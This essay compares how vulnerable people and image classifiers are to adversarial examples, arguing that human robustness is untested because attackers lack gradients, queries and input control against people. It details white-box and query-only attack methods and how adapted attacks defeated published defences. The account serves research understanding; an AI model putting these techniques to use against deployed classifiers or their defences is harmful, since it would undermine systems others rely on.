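# Unequal attacker access in comparing human and machine adversarial vulnerability

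## What is the argument from adversarial examples, and where does the attacker come in?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a system misjudges it. The best-known cases involve photographs and image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "panda" and a degree of confidence. An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters.

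Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they could make the network give a wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly tell the two versions apart. In one set of pictures of quite different things, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". There was earlier work on similar attacks, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 on getting messages past spam filters. But the 2013 finding attracted attention because modern image networks were thought to be good at recognizing images.

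The standard illustration came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the images. Goodfellow and his co-authors then moved the pixel values up or down by .007, about one step on the 256-step scale that computers commonly use to store brightness. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On its own, the added pattern looks like coloured static and nothing like a gibbon. The philosopher Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the network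 classified the pattern, with low confidence, as a nematode worm.

### The definition

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $l$ its correct label, and suppose that the classifier gets the original right, so that $f(x) = l$. An adversarial example is the image $x + d$, where $d$ is a change such that

$$f(x + d) \neq l \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \leq \epsilon.$$

The perturbation size, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually limits the change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than 1% of the range. Some studies instead limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture barely changes. Epsilon values from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

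Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, use this definition and distinguish two goals an attacker may have. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, as in the ostrich example. The panda attack was untargeted. The method altered the image to make the network less likely to label it "panda", without aiming for "gibbon" in particular.

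The definition refers to mistakes, without mentioning the human eye, so that it can apply to people as well as machines. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, warn against two common misreadings: that an adversarial example is an input on which a system departs from human judgement, and that it is a change nobody can perceive. On either reading, people could not have adversarial examples, whatever the facts about their eyes and brains, because anything that changed a person's answer would also change what the person perceived.

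Elsayed and colleagues measure mistakes against the label that people gave the clean image, assuming that a small change does not alter what the picture shows. That assumption holds only while epsilon is small. With a large enough epsilon, the attacker can paint a gibbon over the panda, and "gibbon" is then the right answer.

### How an attacker finds the change

Random changes to an image rarely cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. In two of these networks, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while changes of only about 0.06, computed for each network, caused an error on every image. The errors depend on the direction of the change, meaning which pixels get brighter and which get darker.

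The attacker gets the direction from the gradient, the list of rates at which the network's output changes with each part of the input. Gradients are also how networks learn. During training, a program works out how the error would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. The blog essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as a double-edged sword, since the same calculation, applied to the pixels and not the parameters, shows how to make the error larger. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

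$$d = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The attack changes each pixel by the full epsilon, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps are enough by using a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the total shifts by roughly $1,050m$. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and shift the total by only about $3m$. Real networks are more complicated, but they argued that these networks behave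 enough like a weighted sum for small steps to add up in the same way.

All this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which depends on their access to the model. Researchers describe access in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may do and is trying to achieve. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim to resist attacks is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For the panda, the attacker knew GoogLeNet's parameters, could change each pixel by .007 and wanted the model to output any label except "panda".

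That was a white-box attack, one that uses the target's internal parameters, usually through gradients. A black-box attack uses only the target's answers, or is made without any contact with the target. Each input shown to the target, together with its answer, is a query; when the target is a person, a query is one experimental trial. NIST distinguishes attacks in which the target returns its confidence from attacks in which it returns only a label, which gives the attacker less information.

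An attacker who has had no contact with the target model can still compute an image against a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can inspect, and then try the image on the target. If the image fools the target too, the attack has transferred. According to Buckner, this surprised researchers, who had expected each adversarial example to fool only the network it was made for. Attacks don't always transfer, however. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images computed against one network fooled that network every time and fooled five others between 2% and 29% of the time.

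Defenders can also use the attacker's method. In adversarial training, they train a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them, and the result is called a robust model. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a digit-recognition network, its error rate under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did make mistakes, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

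Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then put the idea in a general form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,l)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x + d, l) \Big].$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. The defender then chooses parameters, in the outer part, that keep this worst-case damage small on average over the images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with many small gradient steps, pulling the image back inside the epsilon limit after each one. Under their strongest attacks, the best digit network still classified more than 89% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%.

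Later work has improved on this, and the images that fool the best robust models now often fool people too, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences but adds that it takes a lot of resources and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The original puzzle remains for networks without such training, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses an image of a panda to introduce it.

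### The argument about understanding

Early on, researchers drew conclusions from adversarial examples that went beyond security. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of fine housefronts with nothing behind them. They wrote that the networks did well on naturally occurring pictures without having learned the concepts that make a label correct, and that success on a test did not show that models "truly understand" their tasks. Mądry and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the models were not learning the underlying concepts in a robust way. The argument has roughly the following steps.

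1. Small changes that leave the object plainly recognisable fool neural networks.
2. Such changes do not fool people.
3. Such changes would not fool a system that understood what it saw.

Therefore, neural networks do not understand what they classify.

Premise 1 is well established for networks with ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the fault was curable, since a deep network with enough units can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, even if ordinary training fails to find one. So the conclusion is best read as a claim about networks as people train them in practice.

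Premise 3, that a certain kind of error is incompatible with understanding, is more philosophical and has its own critics. Buckner discusses experiments from 2019 suggesting that the networks respond to patterns that people cannot make out but that help predict the label. If so, the errors look less like a sign that the networks understand nothing.

Premise 3 is plausible mostly because of the human case. People understand what a panda is, and adding faint static to a picture of one does not make them see a gibbon. So premise 2, the claim that people are immune, provides both the contrast with machines and the main example of what understanding is supposed to look like.

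Many researchers have treated the contrast between human and machine robustness as fact. Carlini and colleagues call the gap "astonishingly large" because an attacker can often reduce a network's accuracy to chance, even when the network is more accurate than people on normal images. They think this suggests a fundamental difference in how humans and machines make decisions, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people who see an image only briefly appear vulnerable to some attacks. Wichmann and Geirhos draw a similar conclusion because nobody knows of an adversarial example, in the strict sense, for human vision.

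### The objection from access

The panda picture is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because the change to it was computed from GoogLeNet's parameters. A person who still sees a panda has only withstood an attack designed to fool GoogLeNet.

Nobody would call a network immune to adversarial examples just because it resisted images computed against a different network. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one digit-recognition network made errors on only 2% of the images computed against a differently built network, but it got every image wrong when they computed the changes against it directly.

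The equivalent test for a person would use changes computed from that person's own visual system. Elsayed and colleagues observed that the usual methods need access to a model's architecture and parameters, and that no one has similar access to the brain. Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that people have adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that such a test is difficult in practice. Human responses vary from one trial to the next and depend on what came before, and an attacker can't get a gradient from a person.

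The access asymmetry is the difference between what attackers can do to a machine and what they can do to a person. According to the access objection, this asymmetry undermines premise 2, because researchers have hardly tested people under the conditions that break machines. People may seem immune only because nobody could look for their vulnerabilities. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly asks whether human vision seems so stable only because nobody knew which changes to imagine.

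Everyday experience is weak evidence that human vision resists adversarial examples. People look at an enormous number of things without mistaking pandas for gibbons, but hardly any of those things were chosen to exploit the viewer's weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues explain why machines need adversarial tests with arithmetic that also applies to human vision. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure.

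The objection is that the evidence for premise 2 is too thin to justify the confidence with which people assert it, not that people have adversarial examples. If a well-equipped attacker could find small changes that fool people, premise 3 would imply that people do not understand what they see either. Most philosophers, and most other people, would rather give up premise 3, and the argument against networks would then fail. If people held out against an attacker with the same advantages that attackers have against networks, the contrast between people and networks would stand, and it would rest on a comparable test for the first time.

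Elsayed and colleagues also point out that a brain known to resist some class of attacks would show engineers that a mechanism with that resistance is possible. If attackers can fool the brain too, they suggest, security researchers should perhaps spend less effort on making models robust and more on designing systems that stay secure despite having insecure parts.

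## What can an attacker do to a model that it cannot do to a person?

An attacker who holds a copy of a neural network has seven advantages over one whose target is a person. They can compute exact gradients, make a huge number of queries, and read graded scores where a person would give only a choice. The network also gives the same answer every time it sees the same image. The attacker can reset or copy the network, practise on an exact duplicate before the real attack, and control every pixel that reaches the target.

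### Exact gradients

A program computes a gradient in two passes. It first runs the image forward through the network to get the loss, then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each value in the image. One backward pass gives the rate of change for all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, and takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

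The standard way to use these rates is projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues built into adversarial training. Let $x$ be the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, and $J$, $\theta$ and $l$ the loss, the parameters and the correct label, as before. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, l)\big)\Big).$$

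The attack runs like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within epsilon of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount, $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than epsilon away from the original, set it back to the limit. The symbol $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for this projection.
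5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss stops rising.

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the label they want. Elsayed and colleagues did this by changing pixel values in steps of 2 on a 256-level brightness scale. They limited the total change to 32, so a pixel needed at least 16 steps to reach the limit.

The steps are small because a gradient describes the network only near the current image, and the best direction can change as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. Harder targets take more steps, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A hundred steps usually take seconds on a modern graphics processor.

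Nobody can run a backward pass through a person, but researchers can run one through a model of the brain. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), for example, applied projected gradient descent to a simulation of a high-level visual area. The gradients are the simulation's, so how well they apply to the brain depends on how closely the simulation matches it.

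### The price of a gradient in queries (author's own arithmetic)

Without access to the parameters, an attacker can still estimate a gradient by asking. The simplest method, one-sided finite differences, nudges one value at a time by a small amount $h$ and records how much the score moves:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to value $i$ alone. This takes one query for the original image and one for each value, or 150,529 queries to approximate what a single backward pass gives exactly.

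A person who answers every 3 seconds for 8 hours a day would give 9,600 answers a day. At that rate, one estimate would take about 16 days, and a million queries would take about 104 days. An attack with 100 steps needs 100 estimates, which would take the person more than four years, working every day.

These figures assume that the person gives an exact numerical score, which makes the attack look easier than it would be. But they also overstate the number of queries needed, because they assume that the attacker slightly changes one value at a time. That is about the least efficient method, and attackers can use far fewer queries by changing many values at once in random directions.

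Experiments on people are small by this standard. Participants in the study by Elsayed and colleagues completed between 140 and 950 trials each. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), 14 people each did 1,100 trials with images 224 pixels square. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a larger collection of more than 85,000 laboratory trials, but these came from 90 people, an average of under 1,000 each. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gathered 10,080 human judgements on 1,008 images, or ten per image, after a program had optimised the images against models.

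To check their attack, Mądry and colleagues took five images and restarted the attack on each from 100,000 random points, to see whether some starting points led to a much higher loss. None did, which is good evidence that an attack of this kind was not missing much. Nobody has been able to run a similar check on a person.

The closest human equivalent to computing a model's gradient is a method called classification images, or reverse correlation. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes how it works. An experimenter adds random noise to a picture, asks a person which of two categories it belongs to, and repeats this many times. Sometimes the noise changes the person's answer. From the pattern of answers, the experimenter estimates a template $c$, a list of weights such that the function $f(x) = c^{T}x$ makes the same mistakes as the person. The gradient of this function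 is $c$, so psychologists have in effect been estimating people's gradients for years, on the assumption that a person's decision behaves like a weighted sum.

Reverse correlation is slow. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* lists studies that used 700, 2,000, 8,000 and even 20,000 trials. Even 20,000 answers amount to fewer than one for every seven values in a 224-pixel colour image. Prior knowledge helps a lot. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports that starting from a blurred face instead of pure noise cut the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. But the resulting templates are still noisy and blurry, and an attack like the one on the panda depends on fine detail. Such an attack would also need a new template after every step.

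### Graded scores

A typical ImageNet classifier returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels. If a tiny change to the image lowers the probability of "panda" from 57.70% to 57.69%, the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it. A person who says "panda" both times doesn't reveal whether the change helped. The finite-difference method relies entirely on these small differences in probability. If the network returned only its top label, nearly all of the 150,528 differences would be zero.

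Experimenters can get some information from people's response times as well as their choices. When Elsayed and colleagues offered participants only two wrong labels, those who answered quickly leaned towards the label the attack was aiming for, while slow answers showed no significant lean. Comparisons are more sensitive than response times. In the talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) described showing people two altered versions of a picture side by side, with no time limit, and asking which was more cat-like. Changes of only 2 levels out of 256 affected people's answers, although the effects were much smaller than those on models. An attacker could use such comparisons as a rough score, but each one reveals only which picture the person chose.

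### Noise and order effects

If an ordinary classifier gives a different score after an attacker slightly changes an image, the attacker knows that the change to the image caused it, but a person might have answered differently even if the image had stayed the same.

Psychologists measure a person's internal noise by showing them the same images twice. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that any inconsistency between answers to identical images must come from noise inside the person. This noise can be large even when nothing is hard to see. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that people choosing between two gambles of similar value reversed their choice about 25% of the time when they saw the same pair again. In one analysis that allowed for a gradual drift towards safer options, more than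 14% of repeated answers were still inconsistent. When one gamble was plainly better, inconsistency fell to 2% to 6%.

People are least consistent when the options are close, both in choosing between gambles and, as Sanborn and colleagues find, in perception. This hinders an attacker, who needs the most precise information near the point where the answer changes.

The cost is easy to work out, again as the author's own arithmetic. Suppose that a person picks "gibbon" over "panda" half the time, and that some change to the image raises this to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the attacker needs

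$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^{2} \approx 4{,}900 \text{ trials.}$$

Learning whether one change had any effect would therefore take about four hours of answers. Testing all 150,528 values this way would take about 210 years. A slight change to a single value would surely have a much smaller effect than the two-percentage-point shift assumed here, and halving that shift to one point raises the number of trials to about 19,600.

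The formula also treats every answer as independent, but human answers are not. Sanborn and colleagues describe long-range autocorrelation, in which noise on one trial resembles noise on trials long before and after it. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* describes three order effects that are more specific. Priming makes a response easier after a related stimulus. Adaptation pushes judgements away from what the person saw before, after long exposure to it. Serial dependence pulls judgements towards recent stimuli or answers.

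Serial dependence is a particular problem for an attacker trying to measure a gradient. If the attacker shows a person two nearly identical images in a row, the second answer will tend to drift towards the first, which will probably shrink the difference the attacker wants to measure. Shuffling the images helps, but it only spreads the bias around, so the attacker needs more trials.

Noise in a person's answers can also help an attacker. If someone says "panda" 70% of the time, the attacker can measure whether a small change shifts that percentage, given enough repetitions. If the person always said "panda", the attacker would learn nothing until a change was large enough to flip the answer. Noise also complicates the definition of success, because $f(x + d) \neq l$ on a single trial could be an accident. The sensible test is whether the change makes a wrong answer the most likely one.

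### Resets, copies and practice

Queries do not change a network that nobody is updating. When Mądry and colleagues began restart number 100,000, the network was exactly the same as at the first. By then, a person would have seen a great many odd pictures of the same object and might have learned what to look for.

An attacker can run a thousand copies of a network and get answers to a million queries in the time one copy takes to answer a thousand. Recruiting a thousand people gives a similar speedup. At 3 seconds an answer, they could answer a million queries in 50 minutes, while one person would need 104 eight-hour days, so the number of queries looks like much less of an obstacle. But people differ from one another, so pooling their answers gives a direction that works on the average viewer, if there is one, and misses any weakness peculiar to an individual. That may be good enough for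 a claim about human vision in general.

An attacker with an exact copy of a model can also fail thousands of times in private, then show the real target only an image that they already know will work. To attack a person, they have to practise on other people or on models and hope that the attack transfers.

### Control of the input

An attacker who feeds an image file to a network controls every input value. This control matters because the tiny changes in a gradient attack add up only if they reach the target as computed.

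The human eye has high resolution only in the fovea, which covers roughly the central 5 degrees of vision, and resolution falls off towards the edges. Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures 14.2 degrees wide, so only about a tenth of each picture could fall on the fovea at once. Fine changes elsewhere in the picture would have no effect, because the eye could not detect them.

The eye also moves constantly, even when a person stares at one spot. According to *The effects of fixational tremor on the retinal image*, these small movements can shift an image across dozens of light-sensitive cells every second. Microsaccades, the small involuntary jumps of the eye, range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), according to *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The sharpest part of the eye resolves about 1 arcminute. In a 224-pixel image 14.2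 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 3.8 arcminutes, so the largest jumps would move the image by about 26 pixels.

An attack on a person is still possible. When the eye moves, the picture and the added pattern shift together on the retina, so the attacker needs a pattern that works at many positions. The retina's blur rules out some patterns, but an attacker can account for it in advance. Elsayed and colleagues did this by adding a layer to their models that imitates the blur and still lets gradients through. They also showed each image for only about 65 milliseconds, which left the eye little time to explore it.

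An experimenter can hold an image still on the retina for longer by tracking the eye and moving the display to match. But the image fades within several seconds and can disappear entirely, according to *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements*.

### Obstacles that stop an attack and obstacles that only slow it down

Noise and eye movements might be what protect people, and some evidence from machines supports this. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two models that take several low-resolution glimpses of an image from different points. Under black-box attacks, these models were two to three times as robust as a standard network.

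A defence that resists standard attacks can still fail when the attacker has full access to the model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence partly modelled on the eye. It stacks several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise, shifts and small colour and contrast changes, and classifies them together. It also combines the predictions of several layers of the network. The defence did well against standard attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions were hiding gradients useful to an attacker. With attacks adapted to the defence, they cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

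Athalye and colleagues had seen the same thing on a larger scale. Of nine defences from a 2018 conference, seven worked by making gradients missing, random or otherwise useless. They got past six completely and one partially. Where a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where part of a defence had no usable gradient, they ran it normally in the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In most of these cases, images that fooled the model still existed and the defence had only made them harder to find.

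People have no readable gradient and give noisy answers, so a failed attack on a person is weak evidence of robustness, much as it was for those defences. The comparison is limited because the defences were added to networks that were already vulnerable, and nobody knows whether human vision has a similar underlying vulnerability.

It helps to separate what better tools could change from what comes with having a person as the target.

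| Advantage the attacker lacks | What better tools or more effort could supply | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Approximate ones, from an accurate model of the viewer | The error in the approximation |
| Many queries | More participants and more time | People are slow, and they tire |
| Graded scores | Ratings, response times, comparisons, brain recordings | Each measurement is coarse and noisy |
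| Repeatable answers | Averages over many trials | Noise in every single answer |
| Resets and copies | Fresh participants | People remember, and no two are identical |
| Practice on a duplicate | Practice on similar people or on models | Uncertainty about transfer |
| Pixel-exact control | Brief flashes, eye tracking, models of retinal blur | The eye's uneven resolution |

Sanborn and colleagues review experiments in which most of the noise in people's responses arose in the brain's own computations, and little came from the senses or the hand. The noise is therefore largely a property of the kind of system being tested, and a better screen or button would not remove it.

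An attacker can't read a gradient directly from a person, but one may still exist. If the probability that someone answers "panda" varies smoothly with the image, that probability has a gradient at every point.

### Where attackers of people have the edge

Some differences favour attackers who target humans. These attackers are usually human themselves, so they can use their own perception as a rough surrogate model of the target's. A forger or a camouflage designer can look at the work and judge whether it would fool somebody. But a person can't tell by looking at the static added to the panda image how it will affect GoogLeNet's classification.

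Human targets can also say what they noticed and why they hesitated. They can do a new task, such as judging which picture is more cat-like, after one sentence of instruction. People are easy to find, while many companies keep their models' parameters secret and limit how often anyone can query them.

This intuitive knowledge is most useful for large changes, such as a disguise, a misleading context or a well-timed distraction, and helps little in deciding which of 150,528 values to raise or lower. A human attacker could recognise a successful small change by looking at it, but would first have to come across one.

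## How vulnerable are models when the attacker has only queries?

Researchers can also take most of these advantages away from someone attacking a network. They can hide the parameters and let the attacker see only the network's scores, then only its labels, and finally nothing from the target at all. If networks kept failing under these conditions, some of the contrast between people and machines would be real; otherwise, people's apparent immunity could be due to access alone.

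### Full access as the reference point

With full access, an attacker can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier wrong on nearly every image, so robust models are a more informative benchmark. Researchers usually test them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks them by their accuracy under attack. For ImageNet, the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or about 0.016, which is roughly twice the change to the panda image.

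In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) rank a robust version of Swin-L first, with 59.56% accuracy under attack. Swin-L is a large image network with almost 200 million parameters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% for the same model on a sample of 1,000 images, down from 79.7% on unaltered images. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) name a newer defence, MIMIR, as the state of the art on the leaderboard. A classifier near the top therefore gets about two in five images wrong under full attack, and it would get about half of those wrong without the attack.

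### Estimating the gradient from scores

Nudging one value at a time takes 150,529 queries per gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. They generated a pattern of random static, added a little of it to the image, subtracted the same amount from a second copy, and compared the network's scores for the two. After $n$ patterns, the estimated gradient is

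$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives the attacker's target label $y$, $u_i$ is the $i$-th pattern, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the static. If adding a pattern raises this probability more than subtracting it does, the estimate moves towards that pattern in proportion to the difference. For small $\sigma$, the bracket is close to $2\sigma\,(u_i \cdot \nabla P)$, so each pattern contributes about $(u_i \cdot \nabla P)\,u_i$. Over many random patterns, the average of these contributions approaches the true gradient, $\nabla P$.

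Estimating the gradient from $n$ patterns takes $2n$ queries, whatever the size of the image, but a small $n$ gives a crude estimate. By a rough calculation, 100 patterns on an image with 150,528 values give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.026, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A random direction would typically reach 0.0026. An attack can still make progress with such an estimate, because even slight agreement with the true gradient adds up over many values and steps.

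Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in projected gradient descent against Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network. Epsilon was 0.05, and each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random. They tried three levels of access:

- In the query-limited setting, the network returned a probability for every label.
- In the partial-information setting, it returned only its top label and that label's score. The attack started from a picture of the target class, then alternated between pulling it closer to the original image and raising the target's score.
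- In the label-only setting, it returned just the top label. To rebuild a score, they added random noise to the image many times and measured how well the target label survived.

| What the network returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores hardly protected the network, but the attack then needed more than 200 times as many queries. With only labels to work from, the attackers had to add noise to turn a yes-or-no answer into a graded one, whereas a person's answers are already noisy.

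The same team made a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few labels. Another company, Clarifai, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions at the time, so a million queries would have cost at least $2,400.

### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without a gradient estimate altogether. Their attack needs scores, but uses them only to check whether a random change helped:

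1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full epsilon at random.
2. Pick a square at random and set the change to each colour inside it to plus or minus epsilon.
3. Query the network. Keep the square if it reduces the lead of the correct label over the best wrong one, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes.

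The attack was run on three ordinary ImageNet networks with epsilon at 0.05, and any wrong label counted as success. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16. The averages were higher, at 197, 73 and 31, because a few images took many more queries than the rest. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of images within the limit of 10,000 queries.

A median of 1 means that the stripes alone changed VGG-16's answer on at least half of the images. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise rarely causes errors, but here epsilon was seven times the panda change, and only the colours of the stripes were random. The choice of stripes relied on knowledge of the target. These networks detect features with small square filters, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that fine stripes disrupt them. When they changed scattered pixels instead of squares,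 the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. Someone attacking people would need similar knowledge of which patterns human vision handles badly.

Random search sometimes finds failures that a gradient attack misses. On a digit-recognition network from Mądry and colleagues, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8% when the change to each image was limited to 2.0, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, cut accuracy to 16.7%. It did better because the network's gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now includes the Square Attack.

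### Walking along the boundary with labels only

When a network returns only a label, an attacker can see the effect of a small change to an image only near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that stays near this boundary. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original, whereas most attacks start from the original.

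The program can start from static that the network labels as something else or, in a targeted attack, from a picture of the target class. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that keeps the same distance from the original, followed by a small move closer. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and otherwise returns to the previous one. It also adjusts the size of its moves so that about half of the sideways moves leave the label wrong, which indicates that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale.

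In one example, the Boundary Attack gradually changed a picture of a Dalmatian to look like a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Finding the smallest possible change took far more queries, an average of 1.2 million per image on ResNet-50. DeepFool, a gradient attack, found similarly small changes with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack also worked on Clarifai's commercial systems for recognising brands and celebrities, although most of the changes were larger and some left slightly noticeable noise.

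The Boundary Attack learns nothing from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those answers too. Their attack first finds a point $x_t$ on the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the stretch between an image with the right label and one with a wrong label. It then estimates the gradient's direction from labels alone:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

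Each $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a very small step, and $\phi$ is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. Each query therefore counts for or against one direction. $B$, the number of these queries, starts at 100 and grows as the attack goes on. The program takes a step in the resulting direction, then searches for the boundary again, now closer to the original.

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images and measured the largest change to any pixel value that it needed to fool the model. The median was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000, and 0.007 after 20,000, which is the size of the panda change. The Boundary Attack's median after 1,000 queries was still 0.262, a change anybody would notice. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median for them was 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

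### Fewer queries with help from a surrogate

Since then, the biggest reductions in queries have come from using information gathered without querying the target. An attacker who can inspect a surrogate model can use it to guess which changes will work, then use queries only to check and correct the guess. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of such work. One example, DifAttack, trains a network on pairs of clean and attacked images to separate what the picture shows from what the attack added, then searches only over what the attack adds.

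Xu and colleagues measured how much surrogate models help a label-only attack on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. An attack counted as a success if the root-mean-square change to the image's values was below about 0.03. Without a surrogate, their method succeeded on 16% of images after 2,000 queries and 31% after 10,000. When the method also tested the gradients of two surrogate networks alongside its random directions, success rose to 49% and 79%. ConViT, which shares its basic design with the version of CLIP under attack, helped slightly more on its own than the other surrogate, ResNet-50.

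The lowest query count comes from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which combines a change built on a surrogate model with the Sign Flip Attack, an existing label-only method. Sign Flip normally has to find a first successful change itself. When it started from a change computed on CLIP, the average number of queries against ResNet-50 fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Epsilon was 16/255, about nine times the size of the panda change, so the changes were not especially subtle.

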